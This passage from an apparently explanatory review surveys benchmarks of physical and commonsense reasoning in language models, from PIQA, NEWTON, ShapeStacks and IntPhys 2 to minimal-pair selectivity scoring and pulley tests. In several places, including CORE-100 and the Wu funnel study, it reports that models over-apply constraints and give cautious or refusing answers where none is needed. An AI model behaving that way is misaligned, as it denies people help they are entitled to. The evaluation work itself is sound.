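The model fell to chance only on Winogrande. On PIQA it scored 77.1% without seeing the questions, the same score RoBERTa got in 2019 with the questions included. A right answer on PIQA is therefore weak evidence that a model understands the physics. Suppose a model that understands the physics would match the human score of 94.9%, and a model that uses only cues in the solutions scores 77.1%. The first model is then only about 1.2 times as likely to answer a question correctly (0.949 / 0.771).

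Chizhov and colleagues conclude that a benchmark fails to measure common sense if models don't need to see its questions. This doesn't fully hold for PIQA, because some of its wrong solutions are physically wrong whatever the goal. One question is about lifting an egg yolk with a water bottle. The right solution is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and release it, which creates suction. The wrong one says that continuing to push creates suction. Anyone who knows how suction works can reject this without reading the question. Other cues to the right answer have nothing to do with physics, such as language errors, which the audit found in 34% of PIQA's wrong solutions but only 13% of its right ones. The 77.1% figure reflects both kinds of cue in unknown proportions.

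Some of PIQA's answer keys are also doubtful. When Bisk and colleagues looked through RoBERTa's errors, they found that some answers marked wrong were correct, though confirming this took a web search. In other questions both solutions would work, and the key marks the more convenient one as correct. One item asks for the best way to pierce ears, and the keyed answer is to go to a professional, which barely tests physics. If 5% of the keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 95%, and a score of 99% would probably mean that the model had memorised the key.

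Chizhov and colleagues tried to detect faulty answer keys by replacing the right solution with "none of the above", making that the correct choice. Gemma switched to "none of the above" in 24% of the cases where it had originally chosen the wrong solution. It may have rated both original solutions poorly in these cases, which could mean that the one marked correct was a bad answer. Where Gemma had originally been right, it chose "none of the above" only 8% of the time. A model that preferred the trash bag to the tin can would therefore usually choose the tin can once the bag was gone. It could rank two solutions without identifying the worse one as wrong. However, "none of the above" is an odd reply to a request for a pillow, and the wording alone may have made Gemma less likely to choose it.

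### Questions built from the properties of objects

The answers in the NEWTON benchmark come from people's ratings of objects. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Physical Reasoning?*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023) had people rate more than 700 household objects on a three-point scale for eight properties, including brittleness, stiffness and sharpness. At least four people rated each object for each property. The researchers kept an object-property pair only if at least three-quarters of its raters chose the same extreme of the scale, which left 2,800 pairs. A program then inserted the objects into templates to make 160,000 questions.

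In one template, which is close to the question Microsoft put to GPT-4, the model is told "I am packing a backpack" and has to choose which of four objects should go at the bottom. The right answer is the one that people rated as stiff and hard to break. GPT-4 got 95.7% of these questions right, and 87.7% across nine such scenarios. It did worst, at 50.8%, when asked which object to remove before a robot sorted the objects by tossing them into bins.

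GPT-4 did much worse when the researchers asked it directly to rate the objects. It matched the human ratings 49.7% of the time, while people agreed with one another 84.4% of the time. For stiffness, its score was 8.0%. This is hard to reconcile with the backpack result, because choosing what goes at the bottom of a backpack is supposed to depend on stiffness.

The rating questions are probably part of the problem. They offer "moderate" as an option, but the researchers had removed every object for which that was the right answer, so a model that cautiously chooses it always loses marks. Wang and colleagues list excessive caution among the typical errors. Some models also seem to have given the same answer to every question about a property, since three scored exactly 61.9% on surface smoothness and five scored exactly 6.1% on brittleness. One of these models, the tiny Flan-T5-Base, beat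 GPT-4 on elasticity by 79.8% to 51.3%, which is unlikely to mean that it knows more about elasticity.

NEWTON's size is also a limited advantage. A program can fill the backpack template with thousands of combinations of objects, but all the resulting questions describe the same situation and can be answered with the same rule. A model that has learned to put sturdy things at the bottom will get nearly all of them right.

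### Judging whether a pictured stack will fall

An image test can ask about a particular arrangement of objects, for which general advice about packing is not enough. In ShapeStacks, a model sees computer-generated pictures of two to six stacked objects from several angles and says whether the stack is stable. The answer comes from physics. At every level, the centre of mass of everything above must lie over the area where it rests on the object below. The centre of mass is the average position of the weight, so for objects with masses mᵢ at horizontal positions xᵢ it is

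x̄ = Σ mᵢxᵢ / Σ mᵢ.

Three equal cubes, each 10 cm wide, are stacked with their centres at 0, 4 and 8 cm, measured sideways from the middle of the bottom cube. The top cube is stable on the middle one, which extends from −1 to 9 cm. But the centre of mass of the upper two cubes together is at (4 + 8) / 2 = 6 cm, beyond the bottom cube's edge at 5 cm, so they fall. Someone who checked only that each cube's centre was above the cube beneath it would have called this stack stable.

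The same shortcut can also misclassify a stable stack as unstable. If the middle cube is centred at 6 cm, it would tip off the bottom cube without the top cube in place. With the top cube centred at 2 cm, the combined centre of mass of the upper two cubes is at 4 cm, and the stack holds.

In *From Diagnosis to Improvement*, Han, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested models that accept both pictures and text on 888 of these stacks. OpenAI's o3 did best with 64.1%, followed by o4-mini with 59.3% and GPT-4o with 56.0%. None of the nine open models reached 60%. Human experts scored only 77.9%.

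The researchers read the models' written reasoning and found three main kinds of error.

- *Perception*: the models usually got the number and colour of the objects right but misjudged small sideways shifts between layers.
- *Physics*: a model might, for example, estimate the centre of mass of a cylinder lying on its side as if it were upright.
- *Logic*: some models argued that a stack must be stable because it was not moving, although the instructions said that the picture showed a single moment.

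Han and colleagues consider the perception errors the most important, because a model that misreads the shifts will calculate from the wrong positions. In the worked example, reading 8 cm as 5 cm would put the calculated combined centre of mass at 4.5 cm, making a falling stack appear stable.

The models also had strong biases that their overall scores do not show. InternVL3-38B tended to call stacks stable and Gemma 3 27B tended to call them unstable, yet their scores were nearly identical, at 54.7% and 55.0%. Most models predicted a fall more often for taller stacks. This effect partly persisted even when the researchers made a stack taller by repeating its cubes without moving them sideways, which leaves the balance essentially unchanged.

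Training can greatly raise a model's ShapeStacks score without producing a general grasp of balance, so the score alone can overstate what the model understands. Han and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 13,618 other ShapeStacks examples. Its score rose from 52.2% to 77.1%, close to the experts' score. The trained model reached 65.8% on flat, two-dimensional towers. On a test of support in which outside forces act on the objects, its score rose only from 50.4% to 50.9%.

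Newer models have done better on some picture questions. *PhysicsMind* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 70% of questions about centre of mass correctly, where chance is 25%. Corrected for guessing, its score is 60%, compared with 28% for o3 on ShapeStacks. The questions differ, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement comes from the model.

### Possible and impossible events

Developmental psychologists test babies' grasp of physics by showing them impossible events, such as an object passing through a wall, and measuring whether they look longer. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method for AI systems. Its 1,416 short videos, made with a video-game engine, test whether a model expects objects to continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along unbroken paths and not pass through one another.

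Each scene has four versions. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path that may have a brick on it. If the brick is there, the ball should hit it and change direction. Otherwise, it should roll straight on. The four videos show each movement with and without the brick, so each movement is possible once and impossible once. A model that attended only to the ball, or only to the brick, would get half of the videos right. The design applies the idea of the minimal pair, two questions that differ in one fact, to video.

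People got 96.4% of the main set right. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 55.6% and GPT-4o got 53.8%, even though Bordes and colleagues ran each model several times and reported its best result. Some models also changed their answers between copies of a scene that looked identical to people and differed only in details such as drifting clouds.

Meta's V-JEPA is a video model that learns by predicting missing parts of videos, and researchers treat a large prediction error as surprise. By this measure, it picked out the impossible events 98.3% of the time on the original IntPhys, which used simple scenes, but only 53.8% of the time on IntPhys 2. The newer videos demand more memory because they have moving cameras and hide objects for longer. V-JEPA might predict that hidden objects persist but lose track of them after a few seconds, or it might have learned something that works only in simple scenes. The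 scores fit either explanation, but they show that the original IntPhys result did not measure intuitive physics in general.

### Carrying out the answer in a simulator

Nobody built the tower that GPT-4 described to Microsoft's researchers. A simulator can build such a structure automatically, so the result can be judged rather than the description. *Exploring Failure Cases in Multimodal Reasoning About Physical Dynamics* (Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy, 2024) describes a test in which models had to explain how someone who can jump only 1 metre could get onto a platform 2 metres high. The available objects were two cubes, a cylinder and a sphere, each about 1 metre across. One version of Llama 2 proposed putting a cube on top of the sphere.

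The researchers built each solution in the simulator, switched on gravity and recorded the share of objects that stayed in place. They scored the choice of objects separately, dividing the number of objects shared by the model's solution and the correct one by the number that appeared in either. The correct solution was a kind of staircase made from two cubes and a cylinder, or two cylinders and a cube. A model that chose two cubes and the sphere would score 2/4, or 0.5.

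A third of the objects stayed in place with ChatGPT's full explanation, and two-thirds with its one-sentence answer. Two solutions had perfect stability scores that were misleading. The larger Llama 2 model mentioned only one object, which stayed in place because nothing else touched it. LLaVA, a model that also accepts images, put both cubes on top of the platform it was supposed to reach, where they were stable but nobody could have used them to climb up.

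The answer key may also have been wrong. On a plain reading of the puzzle, a single cube is enough, because one can jump 1 metre onto the cube and another metre onto the platform. The scoring required three objects, so Llama 2 got 0.33 for choosing one. Simulated gravity can show whether a structure stands, but people still have to decide what the structure is for and which solutions to accept.

In *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) let models control a body in Animal-AI, a simulated arena with tasks that copy laboratory experiments on animals. The player collects green and yellow balls, which may be behind walls, up ramps or out of reach without a tool. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each received a picture of the arena and replied with commands such as "turn 90 degrees" or "go forward 10 steps". Each model attempted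 each of the 40 tasks three times, and the researchers compared the models with 59 children aged 6 to 10 who had done the same tasks.

The models managed some of the simplest tasks and very few of the harder ones. The children did better at every level. Adding a worked example with pictures to the instructions made no consistent difference.

Mecattaf and colleagues argue that these tasks have better construct validity than written questions because psychologists have already used them to study particular abilities in animals and people. This argument is weaker for the language models, which played under different conditions from the children. A child could change direction at any moment, but a model saw one picture, wrote a series of commands and saw nothing more until it had carried them all out. It could therefore turn all the way round without seeing a ball off to its side. Models had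 at most 30 turns to write commands, and they often lined up with a ball and narrowly missed it. The children could also learn from one task to the next, while the models started afresh each time. A model that failed to find a hidden ball might not have expected the ball to still exist, or it might just have steered badly.

The total score on a test of this kind does not show why a model fails. A model that makes ten attempts at each of ten tasks and succeeds in 60 of the 100 might have mastered six tasks and failed the other four, which would suggest missing skills. It might instead have succeeded about six times in ten at every task, which would suggest unreliable control.

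### When scores for text, images and action disagree

Models from 2023 and 2024 did much better on written tests of physical reasoning than on visual tests or in a simulated arena. GPT-4 scored 87.7% on NEWTON's written scenarios, but its successor GPT-4o scored close to chance on ShapeStacks and IntPhys 2 and did badly in Animal-AI. One explanation is that these models had learned what people write about objects but had no model of the objects themselves. Another is that they had learned some physics but could not interpret images or control movement well enough to use it.

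Giving a model the same problem in different forms can separate these explanations. *SeePhys Pro* (2026) does this with physics problems, moving information step by step from the text into a figure. Researchers classified the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 by hand. When the information was in the text, most errors were in the physics. As more of it moved into the figure, the models increasingly misread diagrams, numbers and labels as well. A low score on the picture version can therefore understate a model's grasp of physics, but misreading a figure cannot explain the errors in the text version.

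The same method would work for a stack of cubes. If a model wrongly says that the pictured stack is stable, a tester can tell it in words that the cubes are centred at 0, 4 and 8 cm. A correct answer would then suggest that the model had misread the picture, while another wrong answer would suggest a problem with its physical reasoning.

Agreement between formats is stronger evidence than a high score in one of them, because shortcuts rarely carry over. Choosing the more natural sentence may work on PIQA but doesn't help with a picture, and predicting that any tall stack will fall doesn't help a model build one. However, the agreement has to be on the same problems. If the models that do well on PIQA also do well on ShapeStacks, this may only be because larger models tend to be better at most things. Han and colleagues found a weak tendency for models with a larger language component to score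 higher on ShapeStacks.

Even when models can use a simulator, their correct answers may not depend on it. *PhysMent* (2026) gave models physics problems about simulated scenes and let them run the simulator over several rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 29.5% to 66.7% as it got more rounds. *PhysMent* also scored how much each model's answers relied on the simulator's output. GLM-5 had the highest score, 0.744, but was fourth in accuracy. DeepSeek R1 had the lowest, 0.514, and still got 48.5% of its answers right, apparently by relying more on prior knowledge.

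## Changing one fact to see whether the answer follows

An overall score combines questions that differ in many ways, so it shows little about which facts a model's answers depend on. A more direct test is to ask a question, change one fact that should change the answer, and ask again. Psychologists developed this kind of control for experiments on animals, which cannot explain their choices.

### Controls from animal research

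In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A 13-member commission concluded in 1904 that nobody was playing tricks. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the horse could see. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right with the questioner in view, but only 2 of 35 with the questioner out of sight. Pfungst noticed that questioners tensed up as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when the horse reached it, which gave Hans a signal to stop. The sums were just as hard with the questioner out of sight, so a horse that could calculate should have kept getting them right.

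The trap-tube task applies the same idea to physics. An animal uses a stick to push food out of a tube with a hole in the middle and a small trap beneath it. Pushing from one end gets the food out, while pushing from the other drops it into the trap. Visalberghi and Limongelli, in *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)*, gave four monkeys 140 trials each. Three performed at chance. The fourth, Rb, reached 95% success in the last 60 trials, but by following the rule of pushing from the end farther from the food. That rule always works when the trap is in the centre. When the experimenters moved the trap off-centre so that the rule would lose the food, Rb succeeded in only 20% of trials.

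Experimenters also turned the tube upside down, which put the trap above the food and made it harmless. They reasoned that an animal that understood the trap would stop avoiding it. A chimpanzee called Megan kept pushing from the end farther from the food in 39 of 40 trials, and her testers concluded that she did not understand the trap. But in a later experiment with harmless traps and the food nearer one end, adult students also pushed from the far end in 36 of 40 trials, although they had avoided every working trap. Pushing from the far end moves the food a shorter distance and carries no risk when the trap is harmless. The inverted tube therefore cannot distinguish an animal that follows a rule without understanding the trap from one that understands it but pushes from the far end out of convenient habit. The off-centre trap is a better control because the rule gives the wrong answer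 there.

### Two reasons for answering "drive"

The leading language models now answer "drive" when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *The Model Says Walk* points out that a model could give this answer either by accounting for the fact that the car must be at the car wash or by following a general preference for driving in walk-or-drive questions, perhaps learned because driving seldom makes a plan fail.

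Asking about a trip to the same car wash to buy a gift card distinguishes the two models. The car is no longer needed, so a model that has accounted for the requirement should now recommend walking, while a model that merely tends to recommend driving will still do so. The two questions form a minimal pair because they differ in one fact, which reverses the answer. The researchers call an unstated requirement, such as having the car there, a "constraint". They label the question Active when the constraint applies and Removed when it doesn't.

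### Selectivity

Let p_A be the share of Active trials in which a model chooses the action that the constraint requires, which here is driving. Let p_R be the share of Removed trials in which it chooses that same action. The model's selectivity is

S = p_A − p_R.

A model that always gets both versions right has a selectivity of 1. A model that always says "drive" has a selectivity of 0 (1 − 1), as does one that always says "walk" (0 − 0) or one that tosses a coin (0.5 − 0.5). On the Active questions alone, these last three models would have accuracies of 100%, 0% and 50%.

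Selectivity can also be turned into an accuracy. On the Removed questions the other action is right, so accuracy there is 1 − p_R, and the average over both versions is

½ [p_A + (1 − p_R)] = (1 + S) / 2.

Subtracting this paired accuracy from the ordinary accuracy p_A shows how far the ordinary figure is off:

p_A − (1 + S) / 2 = ½ [p_R − (1 − p_A)].

Inside the brackets, p_R is how often the model applies the constraint when it is absent, and 1 − p_A is how often it misses the constraint when it is present. Ordinary accuracy overstates a model's performance exactly when over-applying the constraint is the more frequent error.

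Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both score higher on ordinary accuracy than on paired accuracy. On the researchers' 100 best-controlled pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 had a p_A of 1.000 and a p_R of 0.184, which gives a selectivity of 0.816 and a paired accuracy of 0.908. It never missed a constraint, so the gap of 0.092 between its ordinary and paired accuracy is half of its over-applying rate. GPT-5.4 had a p_A of 0.916 and a p_R of 0.306, which gives a selectivity of 0.610 and a paired accuracy of 0.805. It missed constraints at a rate of 0.084, so its gap is half of 0.306 − 0.084, or 0.111. Its ordinary accuracy of 91.6% leaves out the trials where there was no constraint, and GPT-5.4 applied the constraint in nearly a third of those.

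### Changing the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres

The researchers began with seven open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run them and read off the exact probability of each possible next word. After each question they added the marker "Final:" and calculated a score,

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive).

A positive score favours walking. A score of 4.9, for example, means that "walk" is about 134 times as probable as "drive".

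At 100 metres, six of the seven models favoured walking to the car wash in all six phrasings of the question. The researchers then tried 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for both the car wash and a coffee shop. The coffee-shop score should fall as the distance grows, because people walk to a nearby café and drive to a distant one. The car-wash score should favour driving at every distance, because the car has to be there to be washed. If that constraint governed the models' decisions, the car-wash curve would be flat and below zero.

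No model produced a flat curve. For all seven, the car-wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee curve but lay lower by a roughly constant amount:

s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ,

where d is the distance and δ is the shift. The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, and the average shift from −2.0 to −10.1. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, for example, scored 8.4 for coffee 10 metres away and 4.9 for a car wash at the same distance. It switched to driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash, so it still favoured walking a full kilometre to get a car washed. The purpose of the trip had some influence on the answer, but at short distances the preference for walking was stronger.

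OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to favour driving to the car wash at 100 metres, and it did so in all six phrasings. It favoured driving even at 10 metres. But its preference for walking was already weak when the errand was coffee. It scored only 0.9 for coffee 10 metres away, which makes walking about two and a half times as probable as driving. Changing the errand to the car wash lowered the score by 2.5 on average, which was enough to keep it below zero, in favour of driving, at every distance. The researchers conclude that the model answered correctly without the constraint governing its decision.

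The slope of the curve alone is weak support for this conclusion. GPT-OSS-120B chose correctly at all 14 distances, and only the strength of its preference varied. A person who knows the car has to be at the destination might also be surer of driving 100 kilometres than 10 metres. Stronger evidence comes from a wider set of questions where something has to be at the destination. The model answered these in its own words and was right only 31.7% of the time.

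The sweep has two further weaknesses. Besides adding the constraint, the car-wash questions contain the word "car", which often appears alongside "drive" in text. That association could produce part of the shift, and sweeping the distance for the gift-card question would have controlled for it. The added marker made the models choose immediately, without writing any reasoning, which is not how people normally use them.

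The researchers repeated the sweep with a petrol station and a tyre shop and again found similar curves. The tyre question is a poor test because it assumes that one should drive there on a flat tyre, which the paper elsewhere gives as an example of a plan whose precondition is not met. In a sweep about carrying a heavy purchase home, the curves for the two versions were also similar, but the shift was large enough that four of six models chose correctly at every distance. A constant shift can therefore produce correct choices at every distance.

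### Five hundred everyday prompts

To measure how common such failures are, the researchers wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts. Each scenario combines a tempting cue, such as closeness or a low price, with one of five types of constraint. A presence constraint requires an object to be at the destination. The other types cover means that cannot do the job, violated preconditions, services that a business doesn't offer, and missed steps or opening hours. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times, and one of them, Qwen3-32B, also graded all the answers.

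When the constraint applied, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average. Their accuracy was 61.5% for presence constraints and ranged from 81.7% to 93.3% for the other four types. Accuracy also varied with the strength of the cue, which should have had no effect because the cue is irrelevant to the right answer. In 19 scenarios that came in three versions, accuracy was 70.0% with a strong cue ("literally 50 meters from my front door"), 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one ("about 2 miles away").

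Average accuracy was lower, at 73.9%, on the versions without the constraint. This could mean that models tend to give the cautious answer even when it isn't needed, but HOB cannot establish that because its versions differ too much. In one scenario, the task changes from getting a car washed before a road trip to picking up a gift card for a friend's birthday. The two versions differed in length by ten words on average, and only 4 of the 100 pairs the researchers checked met their later standard for a minimal pair.

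### One hundred matched pairs

CORE-100, built to that later standard, is a set of 100 scenarios, each with two versions that differ in length by at most two words. In one scenario, replacing "couch" with "lamp" reverses the action people prefer, because a lamp is light enough to carry. Five trained volunteers rated each version before any model was tested on it, and nobody saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. The 100 scenarios came from 141 candidates, which were kept only if at least four of the five raters agreed on one action and two further people confirmed that only the intended fact had changed.

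The texts are still slightly artificial. The researchers had planned to require an average naturalness rating of 4 out of 5, but lowered the threshold to 3 after finding that 4 would have excluded every scenario.

Ten models answered each question seven times by choosing between two labelled options. The table gives their results in order of selectivity.

| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Paired accuracy |
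|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
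| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

All ten models over-applied constraints more often than they missed them, so ordinary accuracy overstated how well each one did. It also ranked them differently from the paired scores. Claude Opus 4.6 comes first on the Active questions alone but fourth on the pairs, GPT-5.4 falls from seventh to ninth, and DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, though the comparison slightly favours the raters because their agreement determined which scenarios were kept.

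A selectivity score does not show which error a model makes. Claude Opus 4.6 usually got both versions right in 81 scenarios and usually over-applied the constraint in the other 19. GPT-OSS-120B also over-applied it in 19 scenarios, but missed it in 14. Across all ten models, there was only one scenario in which a model usually chose the wrong action in both versions. Random answers would have produced many such cases, so the models' errors were systematic.

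Telling someone to walk to the car wash when they want the car washed is stronger evidence that a model has failed to grasp the situation than telling them to drive there for a gift card. Walking makes the wash impossible, while the driver still gets the gift card. The unnecessary drive resembles pushing food from the far end of an inverted tube. A model could register that the car is no longer needed and still recommend driving because it takes little effort. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding scenarios in which people accepted both actions, but an action that people like less can still work.

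The more serious error was concentrated in presence constraints. Averaged over the ten models, p_A was 0.73 in the 16 presence scenarios and at least 0.92 for each of the other types. GPT-5.4 scored 0.47. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on the car, the models said "drive" in 46% of trials on average. Missing the constraint was the more frequent error here, so ordinary accuracy slightly understated how well the models did on the pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors on the Active presence questions.

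Two further versions of each scenario tested whether models could use the constraint when it was given to them. One added a clause stating the constraint ("the couch is far too heavy to carry"), and the other added an irrelevant clause of similar length about the couch's light gray cover. The irrelevant clause changed accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points. Llama 4 Scout scored 16 points higher with the relevant clause than with the irrelevant one, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 12 points higher. Part of the difficulty for these models was evidently supplying the missing fact, since they could use it when the question included it.

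### Improvements that disappear when both versions count

A prompt can raise accuracy on the original car-wash question by getting a model to account for the car having to be there, or by making it more likely to recommend driving whatever the errand. Jo's interview-style instructions raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 0% to 85%, but Jo didn't test them on a version in which walking was right. The model's written reasoning suggests that it did account for the requirement, though a gift-card version, where the car isn't needed, would have checked this directly.

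The researchers fixed their analysis in advance, then used CORE-100 to test three prompts on four models. The prompts told the model to think step by step, to list the necessary conditions, or to break the goal into parts. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model improved selectivity by more than chance could easily explain. That was DeepSeek R1 with the prompt to break the goal into parts, which raised its selectivity by 0.041.

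A fourth prompt told models to imagine that the most important resource or place was unavailable. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the Active questions stayed almost unchanged, so an ordinary test would have shown no harm. But R1 began to apply constraints where there were none, which raised p_R by 0.31 and lowered its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53.

Automatic grading can also distort the results. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 which constraint a scenario was about and asked it to grade responses from all ten models, including its own, it marked 95 of 96 correct Removed answers as wrong. When given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no errors in 480 gradings. A study that used the first set of instructions would have wrongly reported that the models severely over-applied the constraints.

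### Salience bias

Wu and colleagues call the tendency to work with the prominent details of a request, especially numbers, while overlooking whether the task is possible "salience bias". In one of their questions, the model must work out how many trips a worker will take to move 300 kilograms of fine sand, given the distance, the worker's walking rate, a limit of 8 kilograms per load and a price per trip. The worker has to carry the sand in an open funnel, so it would run straight out.

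The models did worse on questions containing more numbers, and this held within each of the four types of impossible task. But these were different questions, so the ones with more numbers may also have been harder for other reasons. Asking the funnel question with and without its numbers would be a better test.

Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. They took cases in which four models had noticed the problem but carried on anyway, and asked about the impossible step without the surrounding task. Between 90.1% and 96.5% of the answers correctly rejected it. This is good evidence that the wording of a task can keep a model from acting on something it can state. But the models had already shown some awareness of the problem in all of these cases, so the result provides little evidence about the questions in which a model never mentioned a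 problem. Those questions made up 28.6% to 60.0% of the total, depending on the model.

A short instruction to check whether the tools and conditions were suitable raised GLM-5.1's accuracy from 25.9% to 57.4%. But every question in the set describes an impossible plan, and none has a Removed version, so an instruction that made the model object to everything would also raise accuracy. Replacing the funnel with a bucket would create a Removed version. The right response would then be to calculate, starting with 38 trips, and a model that still refused would lose marks.

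### Minimal pairs for the stacking question

The same method could be applied to stacking. The three pairs below illustrate how, though no published experiment has used them. Each pair is meant to distinguish a world model from a specific heuristic that gives the same answer to both versions.

| Question | Fact to change | Answers from a world model | Answers from a heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have to stack a flat box of meringues and a full bucket of sand. Which goes at the bottom? | Meringues become floor tiles | The bucket, then the box | "Flat things low": the box both times |
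| Nine raw eggs are in a 3-by-3 egg tray. Will they survive if I gently lower a flat-bottomed crate weighing 1.8 kg onto them? | 1.8 kg becomes 180 kg | Yes, then no | "A wide, flat load is safe on eggs": yes both times |
| A glass bottle has its cap on. Can I stand a small nail on its head on top of the bottle? | The cap is off | Yes, then no | "Pointed things go last, at the top": yes both times |

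In the second pair, a 1.8-kilogram crate puts 0.2 kilograms on each egg if all nine share the load, and 0.6 kilograms if only the three tallest touch it. The heavier crate would put at least 20 kilograms on some of the eggs and crush them. GPT-4's original advice to spread the eggs out under the laptop fits both the world model and the heuristic, because a laptop is light. The third pair also concerns a detail of GPT-4's answer, in which GPT-4 had placed the nail on the bottle cap. Without the cap, a small nail would drop into the neck.

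Suppose a model puts the bucket at the bottom in nine out of ten trials with the meringues and in eight out of ten with the tiles. Its accuracy on the meringue question is 90%, but its selectivity is 0.1 and its paired accuracy is only 55%. It seems to prefer putting buckets at the bottom.

A tester would also need versions with an irrelevant change, such as a different colour of bucket, to check that the model doesn't change its answer whenever the wording changes. Human raters would have to confirm the answers beforehand, as they did for CORE-100. The tiles and the bucket could perhaps be stacked in either order, and if the raters thought so, the tester would have to drop that pair.

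### Passing without a world model

*The Model Says Walk* limits its claims to behaviour. Selectivity measures whether a model's choice follows the constraint, not how the model arrives at that choice. The distance curves also show only how the output depends on the input. As a next step, the paper suggests examining models' internal activity on pairs like those in CORE-100. Whether any amount of behavioural evidence could make that step unnecessary is a separate philosophical question.

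A minimal pair rules out a heuristic that gives the same answer to both versions, but a model using a slightly richer heuristic may still pass. "Heavy things low" gets the meringue pair right if the box of tiles outweighs the bucket. A tester could then try an 8-kilogram wedding cake and a 3-kilogram toolbox, where that rule would put the cake at the bottom. A model that passed this test too might be following "heavy things low, except fragile ones". For any fixed set of pairs, some list of rules and exceptions gives all the right answers, even if it has to specify each answer separately. Such a list becomes a less plausible explanation as the pairs become more varied, provided the model has not trained on them.

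In *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus*, Tebbich, Emery and Clayton (2006) gave eight rooks a tube with two traps. Seven solved it quickly, and all seven still succeeded when the researchers changed the tube's appearance. If the experiment had ended there, all seven would have seemed to understand the traps. Six of them then failed two further tasks that had no single visual feature in common. The seventh, a female, passed every test, which Tebbich and colleagues regarded as suggestive evidence of sophisticated physical cognition. They could not tell whether she understood the unseen forces involved or had worked out an abstract rule that covered all the tubes.

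## What patterns of error reveal

Successes like the rook's often fit more than one explanation. Errors can distinguish between them, because there are usually more ways to be wrong than to be right. A child who correctly answers 15 to 52 − 37 could have used any of several methods, but if the answer is 25, the child probably subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column. The same method would give 37 for 71 − 48.

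The likelihood ratio applies to wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose processes A and B each get 80% of a set of questions right. When A fails, it always gives the same kind of wrong answer, while B's failures fall evenly into four kinds, one of which is A's. A right answer is equally likely from either process, so its ratio is 1. A's kind of wrong answer has a probability of 0.2 under A and 0.05 under B, which gives a ratio of 4.

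### Mechanical advantage

Pulleys suit this kind of test because a simple rule often gives the right answer and fails in a recognisable way. A pulley system lets a person lift a weight with a weaker pull, and its mechanical advantage is the distance the person pulls the rope divided by the distance the weight rises. With a single pulley fixed to the ceiling, the advantage is 1. Now tie one end of the rope to the ceiling, pass it under a pulley attached to the weight, and then pass it over the ceiling pulley. Two lengths of rope hold the weight, so the tension T in each is half of it. *Working with simple machines* gives the equations for a weight mg raised by a height h:

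2T = mg, so F = mg/2 and s = 2h,

where F is the pull and s is the length of rope pulled. To raise a 100-newton weight by 1 metre, a person pulls 2 metres of rope with a force of 50 newtons. The advantage is 2.

A third pulley that only redirects the rope leaves the mechanical advantage at 2. Counting pulleys gives the right answer for the first two systems but incorrectly gives 3 for the last.

People don't seem to picture the whole system in motion either. *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (2015) describes a 1992 experiment in which the psychologist Mary Hegarty tracked people's eyes as they studied pulley diagrams. She concluded that people work out how each part moves the next, following this chain through the system.

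### Three experiments with pulleys

In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) tested whether language models reason with an internal model of pulley systems. The models received each diagram as TikZ drawing code rather than as an image, and had to work out the arrangement from the coordinates.

In Study 1 the models estimated the mechanical advantage of pulley systems. The researchers drew two systems for each advantage from 1 to 5 and made three versions of each by adding pulleys that only redirect the rope. They also gave the ceiling height, pulley radius and rope thickness three values each, although none of these affects the advantage, which produced 30 × 27 = 810 diagrams. They added stray parts to the code so that its length would not indicate the advantage, and told the models to ignore these parts.

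GPT-4o gave the correct mechanical advantage of a pulley system 26.1% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 23.7%, and two versions of GPT-4 23.4% and 23.1%. Always giving the same number from 1 to 5 would score 20%. The wrong answers were more informative than these scores, because the estimates rose with the number of pulleys, the strongest predictor for all four models. Ceiling height and rope thickness had no detectable effect. When the researchers held the other features constant, only GPT-4o's estimates clearly rose with the true mechanical advantage. For GPT-4o, the standardised coefficient for mechanical advantage was 0.135, compared with 0.464 for the number of pulleys.

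Study 1 rules out blind guessing and heuristics based on drawing size, but pulley counting remains a good explanation. The counting was at least selective, since the count that predicted the estimates excluded the stray pulleys.

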